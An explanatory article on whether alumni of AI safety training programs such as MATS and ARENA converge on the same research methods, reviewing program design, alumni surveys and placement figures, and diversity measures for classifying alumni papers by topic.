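# Do graduates of AI alignment training programs converge on the same methods? How it could be measured and what the evidence shows

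## The training programs and the question of convergence

AI alignment is research aimed at making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Much of it is experimental. Researchers test what a language model can do and tends to do, attack its safeguards, or study its internal computations, which is called interpretability. Researchers in AI control look for safeguards that hold even if the model is working against them, and those in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Theorists study the mathematics and philosophy of agency and safe reasoning. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes governance, computer security and biosecurity.

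Many people now enter AI safety research through training programs, which are courses or mentored fellowships lasting weeks to months. Two of the best known are MATS and ARENA. Some observers worry that graduates come away with the same methods and the same picture of the problem. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that measures this directly, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence such as job placements, paper topics and mentor lists.

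### How the programs work

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) works like an apprenticeship. Each fellow (MATS used to say "scholar") spends 10 to 12 weeks, usually full-time, on a research project under a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. The mentors are researchers at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and its research managers meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and projects that get stuck. Fellows hand in a research plan partway through and present their work at a closing symposium.

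About 75% of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program, so the initial twelve-week course is the smaller part.

MATS sorts its research into broad areas called tracks and smaller groups called streams. A stream is a group of fellows who work on a shared agenda under one mentor, or sometimes several. The cohort that starts in January 2027 has seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists more than thirty streams under Empirical but only six under Theory, and four of those six also appear under Empirical.

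A fellow's freedom within a stream depends on the mentor. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stream, which focuses on theory, mentor and fellow choose a project together, and MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists the criteria as ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. MATS has grown quickly. Its *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort up to then, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year that autumn.

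ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course. Around 30 participants spend four or five weeks in London working through structured exercises, mostly in pairs. The schedule for October and November 2026 began with an optional week on deep learning fundamentals, then covered transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) and interpretability, followed by reinforcement learning and then model evaluations, and ended with a one-week capstone project. The curriculum names TransformerLens, software for looking inside models, and Inspect, a UK AISI library for building evaluations.

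Participants also replicate published results. In one sample exercise, they reproduce a well-known interpretability paper on how a small language model works out which person in a sentence receives something. ARENA suggests applying the same method to other circuits (sets of model components that together perform one task) as a possible capstone, so a taught method can lead directly to a research project.

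Several other programs recruit from overlapping pools:

- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs part-time, remote participants with mentors for three months, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.
- ERA runs a paid 10-week fellowship in Cambridge, with tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety.
- Pivotal brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks, each with an external mentor, and extends strong projects by up to six months.
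- PIBBSS, whose parent organisation now calls itself PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence), recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, for about three months.
- AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which participants propose and lead the projects and others join their teams.

Some people attend more than one of these programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, counts 13 links between MATS and SPAR and 7 between MATS and ARENA, so a comparison of MATS alumni with ARENA alumni will include some people in both groups. ARENA, Pivotal and PIBBSS have also worked out of the same London building, alongside Apollo Research, which hires from the programs.

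### The worry, and what MATS says to it

Most complaints about sameness concern the whole field, with the programs as one cause among several. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, argues that a few ideas dominate and research gathers in small clusters because funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities. It lists MATS and ARENA among the programs funded by a close-knit group of like-minded donors. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes. Academics who study language processing have complained in the press that eager trainees in this area keep rediscovering existing methods. The article relies on interviews and examples rather than counts, and it says little about alumni as a group.

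In the discussion of *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*, one researcher doubted that the field was as much of a monoculture as the post suggested. The researcher wrote that they had started safety work while disliking the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the field's founding organisation.

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written in 2023 when MATS was still called SERI MATS, makes two objections. The first is that MATS taught too little about how to do research. In the previous cohort's seminars, the author found one debate that touched on research strategy, one session on technical writing, and nothing else on method. The letter argues that fellows would have to absorb philosophy of science from their mentors by "osmosis" in months, while doctoral students have years. The second objection, which is not quite a complaint about identical graduates,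 is that newcomers crowd onto large language models even though paradigms in machine learning come and go.

The letter-writer argued in the comments that, given limited resources and short timelines, the field should probably develop only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer.

If fellows learn method mainly by osmosis, from watching one mentor, they should come to resemble others in the same stream, but not necessarily fellows in other streams. A commenter added that people learning interpretability often take their projects from a list of open problems published by Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, and often do so for practice. This could also make early projects similar, but some of that similarity could fade once people choose their own problems.

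MATS's director replied in the same thread that the program supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might pay off in different worlds. The examples included tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, the mathematics of how selection shapes agents, and research on preventing conflict between AI systems. MATS also described a curriculum that has participants read widely and notice gaps before going into depth, but it confirmed that mentors have the final say on which projects they offer.

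Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, addressed a related concern, that fellows might defer to their mentors and stop examining assumptions. Kidd replied that MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn a mentor's model of the problem without adopting it on authority. The seminars include opposing views. Fellows share offices with their own stream, but MATS tries to split streams up for housing and discussion groups. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a plan with a threat model (an account of how AI could cause the harm in question), a theory of change and concrete next steps. Several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

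Whether MATS fellows converge on the same methods has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the program's design. The portfolio can span many agendas while most of the places go to a few similar ones. Mixing the streams is meant to expose each fellow to more views, but it could also make the cohort more alike, since ideas that win arguments can spread to everyone. Having every fellow write a plan under the same headings may prompt independent thought, or it may teach them all to talk about risk in the same way.

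Less deference can also cause problems. Newcomers who never learn what experienced researchers know tend to repeat old mistakes, and a field full of such newcomers would look varied without having made more progress.

### What would count as convergence

Methodological homogenization here means a fall over time in the variety of methods, tools or framings that a group of researchers uses. At least four things can converge, each independently of the others.

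Topics are what people study, such as deception by models or the security of model weights. Tools are the software, models and datasets they work with. A recipe is a reusable experimental design. A common one is to fine-tune an open model to misbehave and then test whether a detector flags the misbehavior. A framing is a researcher's account of what the risk is, which problems matter and how research would reduce the risk.

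Two alumni might both study deception but use different methods, one reading a model's internal activations and the other writing behavioural tests. Two others might both build tests in Inspect but study different topics, such as biological knowledge and sabotage of code. Someone who expects AI systems to scheme against their developers can use the fine-tuning recipe, and so can someone who thinks that fear is overblown and wants to show how weak the evidence is. Topic, method, tool and framing therefore have to be measured separately. Topics are the easiest to count because they appear in titles and abstracts, and framings are the hardest because papers often leave them out.

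Low variety is also different from falling variety, so a single snapshot of alumni work can show that a program is narrow but not that it has homogenized. A program in which eight out of ten fellows work on interpretability every year for five years is narrow, but it has not homogenized. A program whose fellows spread evenly over ten areas at first and over six areas five years later has homogenized, though it is still more varied than the first program.

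Whether convergence is measured within programs or between them matters just as much. If one program trained only interpretability researchers and another only governance researchers, each would be uniform, but the field would still get both. If every program instead offered the same seven areas in the same proportions, with the same mentors' papers on the reading list, the programs would be interchangeable even though each looked varied. One of PIBBSS's stated aims is to diversify the technical bets the field makes and the talent it draws on, so any contribution it makes would show up mostly as differences between programs, which a study of MATS alone would miss.

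### Four explanations for similarity

Suppose someone does find that alumni resemble each other. There are at least four reasons why they might, and each predicts something different.

The first possible explanation is selection, meaning that similar people applied and got in. ARENA advertises in what it calls relatively narrow channels, such as the job board of 80,000 Hours (a careers organisation) and established AI safety mailing lists, because it wants applicants who already know the field. If selection explains the similarity, the similarity should already be visible in application materials and should not grow during the program. Applicants who narrowly missed a place should also go on to do much the same work as those who got one. Selection need not make participants alike in every way, though. The same ARENA cohort included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle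 physics.

If training were the cause, by contrast, similarity would grow during the program, be strongest in whatever the program teaches, and last after the program ends. In ARENA's surveys of the course that ended in June 2026, participants' average rating of their own competence in evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. This is evidence that 26 people feel able to use a shared set of methods, but it doesn't show whether they go on to use them, or use them in place of other methods. A training effect would also make fellows who stay for a long extension converge more than those who leave after twelve weeks. However, mentors' endorsements help decide who stays, so that comparison can't cleanly separate training from selection.

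Mentor supply means the number of mentors available in each area and the number of places each mentor is given. Fellows can only join streams that exist. In SPAR's spring 2026 round, about 58 projects fell under alignment, evaluations and control, 18 under mechanistic interpretability, 7 under philosophy of AI and 6 under AI welfare. A program with that mix of projects would produce uneven work even if applicants' interests were spread evenly across the areas. If mentor supply drives convergence, fellows' topics should shift within a cohort or two when mentors in an area leave or arrive, whatever the applicants wanted. Similarity should be high within streams and much lower between them. If supply is the only cause, alumni should also drift back towards their own interests once they are free to choose, which a lasting training effect would prevent.

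Convergence among alumni could also reflect change across the whole field. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, describes a shift towards more pragmatic and empirical work. One early step was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper with Dario Amodei as lead author that appeared in 2016, five years before MATS began. If alumni are only following the field, researchers who never attended a program should show the same trend at the same time, and the gap between the two groups should stay constant.

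In practice, the four will be hard to separate because the field's interests influence who becomes a mentor, mentors help choose the fellows, and some fellows later become mentors. Spillover adds to the difficulty. ARENA puts its exercises online and runs a Slack group for people studying them independently, so a researcher who never attended may have learned the same tools. Comparing attendees with such a person would show little difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that the course has little influence.

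### Is convergence bad?

Convergence might be good. Results are easier to compare when people use the same libraries and tests, and a second team can rerun an experiment without rebuilding it. A newcomer who knows the common tools can be useful to an employer within days. The open letter complained that much alignment writing on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish, "doesn't stack", meaning that later work doesn't build on earlier work. Shared methods are one obvious remedy. The letter also argued for putting most effort into approaches that already have momentum, because developers are more likely to apply them.

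The drawbacks are harder to see from inside. If everyone relies on one method and it is flawed, every result has the same flaw, and agreement between teams is no longer much evidence that they are right. Approaches without a mentor or a software library may go untried regardless of their merit. *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* argues that people who agree work together efficiently but tend to share blind spots, and that the feedback that would expose those blind spots gets weaker. The essay is about the effective altruism movement and has no data on training programs, so it suggests how convergence could cause problems in them but not how large those problems would be.

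Much of the disagreement is about whether existing approaches are enough. The letter's author thought that a handful of them, applied together, would cover most of what matters and leave no gap that only a wholly new idea could fill. MATS's director thought there was some chance that alignment needs radically new paradigms. Someone who puts that chance near zero can welcome convergence as focus, but if it is thirty percent, say, a program that trains people to use current methods very well could still leave the most important work undone. People also disagree about language models. The letter's author thought that training built around them risks becoming outdated when the paradigm changes, while a commenter replied that solving alignment in the current paradigm would be excellent practice for the next.

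## What placement records and alumni surveys show

Programs publish more about where their alumni work than about the methods they use. Most of the figures come from the programs, which use them partly to persuade applicants and funders that people stay in the field. Most of the MATS alumni who answer surveys have stayed in the field. But job records rarely include the methods people use, so they are only indirect evidence of whether graduates converge.

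### MATS's 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful.

With that response rate, the percentages are very uncertain. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't answer. The share in alignment would be about 36% instead of 78% if none of those 85 did alignment work, and about 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form from MATS, so the true share was probably below 78%, though the survey doesn't show how far below.

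The sample is also small. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4% after finding that it had counted four people by mistake. Two had finished the program too late to be in scope, and two had answered after MATS collected the data for its statistics. In a sample of this size, a research approach that 2% of alumni pursue would appear as one or two people, or not at all. This is a serious limitation because rare approaches are the most likely to disappear if a group is converging.

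Respondents' own descriptions of their work are more useful here than the percentages. One was working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what they called "prosaic agent foundations" (agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agency). Another was co-founding a for-profit safety company, and a third was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Career plans were just as mixed. One person wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government, and one was applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. Another was about to join an Anthropic team that builds model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it.

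So at least some alumni of the same program went in quite different directions, but MATS chose which answers to print. It also noted that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue in research, but didn't give a number. If MATS sorted every answer by research approach and asked later cohorts the same question, it would have at least a rough trend.

Among respondents, 82% said peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Through the program, 63% had met a research collaborator, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about. One person wrote that the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another described learning about the field as "an osmosis process" involving seminars, peers and parties. The 2023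 open letter had also used the word "osmosis", but as a complaint.

These contacts could make alumni more alike, but they could also bring together people with different skills. A count of people who met a collaborator includes both a theorist who teams up with an engineer and two interpretability researchers who met in the same stream.

### Later totals and a second survey

Since then, MATS has mostly published totals in its calls for applications. In 2025 it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026 applications, it reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, with about 80% of alumni working in safety or security and about 10% having co-founded a start-up in the area. MATS reported 527 alumni by May 2026 and, in August, more than 630 researchers supported. The newest figure on its website is that 75% of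 pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security".

The figure could have fallen from 80% to 75% without anyone leaving, because the newer one includes 2025 graduates, some of whom may still have been looking for a job, and MATS has renamed the category. An earlier MATS follow-up gives some idea of how long the transition takes. About five months after a 2024 extension with 36 participants, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work.

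MATS does not explain how it calculated the 75% figure. In 2024, it was looking up where each alumnus worked because its survey data were incomplete, so the later totals may come from public profiles. If so, they largely avoid the bias that arises when alumni choose whether to respond.

Even an accurate figure for the share of graduates working in safety or security would barely help measure convergence, because it groups together theorists, interpretability researchers and people who protect model weights from theft. The share could stay at 80% every year while everyone in it moved into one kind of research.

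MATS's 2025 call comes closest to giving data on employers. It lists more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Because the list is open-ended and gives no number for each employer, it doesn't show how concentrated the placements are or whether concentration has increased.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An unsigned working document from 2026 analyses 106 of them, but its table and written summary disagree. In the table, the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation ranges from 83% to 100% across cohorts, but the range in the summary is "50–80%+". The benefit that respondents credit to MATS most often in the table is increased skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). In the summary, connections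 and résumés rank above skill.

In the same table, roughly four in five respondents are listed as working at a frontier lab. Nearly all of them are also counted as working at an AI safety organisation, so the two categories must overlap heavily. Given these inconsistencies, the frontier lab column is weak evidence of employer concentration.

According to the working document, the respondents are skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. This bias almost certainly raises the placement rate, but its effect on a measure of convergence is harder to predict. Respondents will look more alike than alumni really are if people who drifted into unusual work no longer feel that MATS surveys are meant for them, but more varied if people with standard jobs at AI companies are too busy to answer. A program could check by looking up the public profiles of a random sample of non-respondents and comparing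 their work with that of the respondents.

### ARENA's surveys and a count of profiles

ARENA asks participants about their careers on the last day of the course, before most of them have had time to change jobs. At the end of the January–February 2026 course, 4 of 29 participants were in a hiring process for a technical safety role, 14 were applying for jobs and 11 planned to apply. Of the 26 people who finished the next course in June, 6 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, 6 were in hiring processes, 8 were applying, 5 planned to apply and 1 intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

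These are mostly intentions. All six people with confirmed jobs had received their offers before the course began, so the course can't have led to those offers. ARENA attributes two hiring processes in the June group, and one in the winter group, directly to participants' attendance.

Eighteen of the 26 people in ARENA's June group said that their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. This would be good evidence about convergence if ARENA had reported what the new goals were. The 18 could have converged, by arriving with different plans and all leaving wanting to build evaluations, or diverged, by all arriving wanting to do interpretability and leaving with different plans.

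In June, ARENA participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. An average can rise while answers spread further apart, so a test of convergence would also need the spread before and after the course.

The most useful data from outside the programs come from the independent analyst who counted the links between fellowships. The analyst manually reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on who chooses to respond, although it presumably misses anyone without a public profile.

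Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one after, so a few did both. MATS alumni more often did another fellowship before MATS (33 of 218) than after it (15). ERA had the reverse pattern, with 8 of its 84 alumni doing another fellowship before and 17 after.

The links fall into a technical cluster and a governance cluster. In the technical cluster, MATS's strongest links were with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA. In the governance cluster, the Centre for the Governance of AI had equally strong links with ERA, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Talos Network. Fewer people moved between the two clusters. For example, there were four links between MATS and Talos.

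People who attend several programs in one cluster are likely to get similar advice and meet many of the same researchers more than once. They also complicate any comparison between attendees and non-attendees. But almost four in five alumni had done only one fellowship, and 12.4% had done another one first. Repeated training could therefore directly make only a minority of alumni more alike, though a single fellowship could also have that effect.

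The analyst also estimated how many alumni were working in AI safety, and put about 4.5% at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. These quick estimates relied on AI tools and personal judgement, with no formal definition of safety work, and the analyst asked readers to treat them as directional. A profile usually lists an employer and a job title, which are enough to track careers but seldom identify the methods a person uses.

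### Why an employer is a poor guide to methods

Large employers run many kinds of research. For example, Google DeepMind researchers gave talks in both the interpretability week and the reinforcement learning week of ARENA's June course. MATS's 2024 survey used categories broader than individual employers, so alumni on safety teams at big AI companies generally ticked the same box as those at small nonprofits. The 29% who did independent research had no employer to classify.

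Alumni can be much more varied in their employers than in their methods, or the reverse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 100 alumni in each cohort, who go to five employers and use four research methods. One measure of variety is the effective number, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same diversity score as the real, uneven ones. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each category's share. Five employers with 20 alumni each have an effective number of 5. If one employer takes 60 alumni and the other four take 10 each, the squares add up to 0.40 and the effective number is 2.5.

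| Invented cohort | Alumni at each employer | Effective number of employers | Alumni using each method | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 |
| Later cohort, one employer dominates | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.5 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 |
| Later cohort, one method dominates | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.0 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.9 |

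In the second row, the largest employer has hired 15 alumni for each of the four methods, and the 40 alumni elsewhere are also spread evenly across them. Someone with only the placement records would conclude that variety had halved, although the mix of methods hadn't changed. In the third row, the placement records match the early cohort's, but most alumni now use the same method.

Placement records would be much more informative if programs recorded each graduate's team as well as their employer. A graduate listed as working at Anthropic could be using almost any method in the field, but adding that they work on model organisms narrows the possibilities a lot. Programs would also have to update the records every year or so, since people change teams without changing employers.

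### What employers look for

Placement also matters because employers may narrow what alumni do, regardless of what a program taught them. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

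MATS sorts people into three types. Connectors create new research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly on existing agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's research. Technical organisations strongly preferred Iterators. MATS later explained that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. If that is right, the variety of paid work depends more on how many agendas have an organisation behind them than on how many researchers there are, since an organisation might grow from 10 people to 30 without adding a new agenda.

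Hiring practices could add to this. Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. They trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellow who wants a job therefore has a good reason to choose a project that an established researcher will recognise as good work. Few people may be able to vouch for an unusual approach. MATS didn't study whether fellows respond to these incentives, but at least some probably do.

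Interviewees also thought three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If employers can't tell the two apart, fellows gain little in the job market from having set their own direction.

Employers may not narrow the field very much. They want people who can carry out an existing agenda, but agendas differ between employers. The organisations in the study also wanted fellows to have a broader view of the field, including which threat models are plausible and which research addresses them.

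Demand may be changing too. A majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, covered the same shift in an interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director. The host attributed the shift to growing organisations and to coding agents, which make it easier to do AI research without strong engineering skills. These are forecasts, and employers who say they will want Connectors in two years may still hire Iterators in the meantime.

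MATS aims for a broad research portfolio during the fellowship, but fellows' work may narrow afterwards. If employers hire mainly from some streams, fellows from other streams have to find a grant, move into academia, start an organisation or change what they work on.

Several respondents to the 2024 survey had founded an organisation to pursue a specific research agenda, and one of them wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". New organisations can add variety that existing employers don't provide, but the published count of founders includes anyone who starts a company, even one that does the same kind of testing as existing companies.

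Better placement records could help test how much employers narrow the range of methods alumni use. If employers cause most of the narrowing, alumni who work independently or in universities should use a wider range of methods than alumni at safety organisations. Within an organisation, alumni should use much the same methods as colleagues who never attended a program. The 2024 survey had about 21 independent researchers, which is barely enough for the first comparison. People with unusual interests may also be more likely to go independent, so a fair test would need data on what each person wanted to work on before they started looking for a job.

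## Measuring the range of topics in alumni papers

You can learn much more about a person's work from a paper they wrote than from their employer's name. Most alumni papers are public, so an outsider could sort them by topic and check whether the range has shrunk. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for several cohorts of a training program, but people who study science routinely do similar ones. They list the papers, decide which ones count, give each paper a topic, calculate how varied the topics are, and compare years. With groups as small as a MATS cohort, the choices made in these steps could easily create a false appearance of convergence or hide real convergence.

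### Listing the papers

MATS already keeps a tracker of each fellow's papers and citations. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the tracker has 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. MATS (2026) used it in a wider analysis of how it selects fellows, dated 10 May 2026. The tables give totals rather than titles, so anyone studying topics would have to search for the papers by author.

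Profile pages on MATS's website would help measure the range of topics in alumni papers. Adam Karvonen's page, for example, lists his cohort (summer 2024), mentor (Neel Nanda), project partner and project. The project was a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

The next decision is what to count as a paper. In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected alignment writing up to early 2022 and found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and applied work as preprints. Leaving out forum posts would therefore miss many of the theorists and make alumni look more alike than they are.

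Including forum posts has its own problem, because a few people write a great many of them. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles that Kirchner and colleagues grouped together as the foundations of alignment. One alumnus that prolific could change the result for a whole cohort. The simplest fix is to give every alumnus the same total weight and divide it among their papers. Someone with ten interpretability papers then counts as much as someone with one paper on game theory, and a paper by three alumni counts towards all three.

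Alumni without papers are harder to account for. In the comments on its review of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS wrote that some mentors play down research output and encourage fellows to change direction often, so that they develop better judgement. Any list of publications will include few of these mentors' fellows. It is also likely to over-represent people who had published before MATS, because in the two cohorts for which MATS scored applicants' publication records, that score was the strongest single predictor of publishing afterwards. Surveys could fill some gaps, and MATS asked about publications in its late-2025 alumni survey.

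### Deciding which papers count

Some alumni papers report the project a fellow did during the program, and others report work the person chose later. An analysis should count them separately, because program projects partly reflect what the mentor wanted. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows told MATS they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. Papers that alumni begin after the program are better evidence of a lasting effect.

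Checking the acknowledgements and co-author lists would separate program papers from later work better than publication dates would. MATS expects fellows to spend the extension turning their projects into what are usually their first publications, so a program paper can easily appear a year after the fellow arrived. Some cases would still be unclear, because alumni often keep working with their mentors.

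It would also help to record what research people did before the program. Karvonen had done independent interpretability research before joining Nanda's interpretability stream. An analysis that began with the MATS project would count Karvonen as one more fellow doing interpretability, without showing that the interest predated the program.

### Giving each paper a topic

The most direct method is to have people read the papers and assign each to a category from a fixed list. Two readers should do this independently, without knowing which cohort a paper comes from, and report how often they agree. This is slow, but a reader can tell what a paper is about.

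A topic model is software that finds groups of words that often occur together and treats each group as a topic. It usually describes a paper as a mixture, such as 60% one topic and 40% another. Another option is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering program then sorts the texts into groups.

Kirchner and colleagues used embeddings. They gave a model called SPECTER the title and abstract of each article, or the first few paragraphs if a forum post had no abstract, and got back 768 numbers per article. They then used k-means, a method that sorts items into however many groups the user asks for, and settled on five. To name the groups, they looked at who had written the most in each, and they checked the names against the most common words:

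- Alignment foundations (988 articles) covers basic concepts and formal theory.
- Value alignment (670) covers ways to learn human preferences and stop AI systems from acting against them.
- Tool alignment (593) covers systems that turn an input into an output, with language models as the main example.
- Agent alignment (567) covers systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning.
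- AI governance (383) covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.

These could serve as ready-made categories for alumni papers, but they are dated. None is specifically for evaluations, AI control or mechanistic interpretability. Most current work in MATS's Empirical track would probably count as tool alignment, so almost any recent cohort would look uniform. Language models that act as agents also blur the line between tools and agents.

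Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of five clusters was partly subjective. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the forum version of the study, still argues that the clusters are less biased than schemes individual researchers drew up by hand. It suggests comparing the clusters with those schemes, since mismatches might point funders to neglected areas.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one of the hand-made maps, lists as many active research agendas as its compilers could find and assigns each piece of work to one group. Its categories are much closer to how alignment researchers describe their own work, but the compilers warn that even a list of links is "plenty subjective".

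Broad categories can hide convergence, because a cohort could narrow from six kinds of language model research to one without leaving "tool alignment". Very fine categories cause the opposite problem, since nearly every paper gets its own category. An analyst should therefore try both and be suspicious of any trend that appears in only one. The analyst also needs a rule for papers that fit two categories. For example, Karvonen's tests for sparse autoencoders are about interpretability, but keyword-matching software might well classify them as evaluations.

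Whatever the categories are, they have to stay the same for every cohort. A topic model run on each cohort separately would produce a different set of topics each time, so the results wouldn't be comparable.

Even good topic labels can fail to show convergence in methods. Kirchner and colleagues warned that articles with similar text don't necessarily share a methodology, and articles that share a methodology don't necessarily have similar text. In 2012, separate communities of machine learning researchers worked on images, language and speech, generally with different methods. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues recount in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) that deep learning then took over one area after another, and that the transformer later became the leading architecture in several of them. Someone counting topics would have seen images, language and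 speech throughout and missed this convergence.

### Calculating diversity

Once every paper has a topic, the analyst can work out each topic's share of the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of a cohort's papers are about interpretability, 20% about evaluations, 20% about control and 10% about agent foundations. Write pᵢ for the share of topic i. Concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

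C = Σ pᵢ²

In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. It is also the probability that two papers picked at random have the same topic, if the first goes back into the pile before the second pick. Economists use the same formula, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The effective number of topics is its inverse:

N = 1 / C

This comes to 2.9 for the invented cohort, so its four topics are about as varied as three equally common ones.

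Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about the topic of a paper picked at random. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The invented cohort has an entropy of 1.22, compared with 1.39 for four equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of 3.4 topics, compared with 2.9 from concentration. The entropy figure is higher because entropy gives more weight to rare topics. Agent foundations contributes about 3% of the cohort's concentration but 19% of its entropy. Reporting both measures makes sense because concern about convergence is partly concern that rare approaches will disappear.

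Neither measure takes account of how different the topics are. A cohort divided between two styles of interpretability gets the same score as one divided between interpretability and game theory. Rao–Stirling diversity deals with this by weighting each pair of topics by the distance between them:

R = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for unrelated ones, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. R is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. If every pair of different topics were at distance 1, R would be 1 − C, or 0.66 in the example.

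More realistically, suppose interpretability, evaluations and control are at distance 0.2 from each other, and agent foundations is at distance 0.9 from all three. The table shows the effect of swapping the shares of control and agent foundations.

| Invented cohort: interpretability, evaluations, control, agent foundations (%) | Concentration | Effective number (1/C) | Entropy | Rao–Stirling diversity |
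|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20, 10 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 50, 20, 10, 20 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1.22 | 0.36 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The swap changes neither the concentration nor the entropy, but Rao–Stirling diversity rises by more than a third because more of the cohort now does work unlike the rest. However, an analyst has to choose the distances between topics, and could do so by asking researchers how similar they think two topics are or by calculating how often the topics appear in the same paper. These methods might give different distances.

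### A model study of AI research

The best template for a study of alumni papers is a study of AI research in general. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) asked whether the field was becoming less varied as deep learning took over. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, up to August 2020, and picked out the AI papers by subject category and by vocabulary typical of AI. They used a topic model to find 750 topics in the abstracts, then dropped 193, most of which were collections of generic academic words.

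They then measured diversity in three ways. The first was balance, calculated from concentration or entropy. The second was Rao–Stirling diversity, for which they treated topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers. The third, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics regardless of how many papers each topic has. In a study of alumni, Weitzman's measure could stay high if one person worked on an unusual topic while everyone else converged. It is therefore useful for checking whether an approach still exists, but not for finding out what most alumni do.

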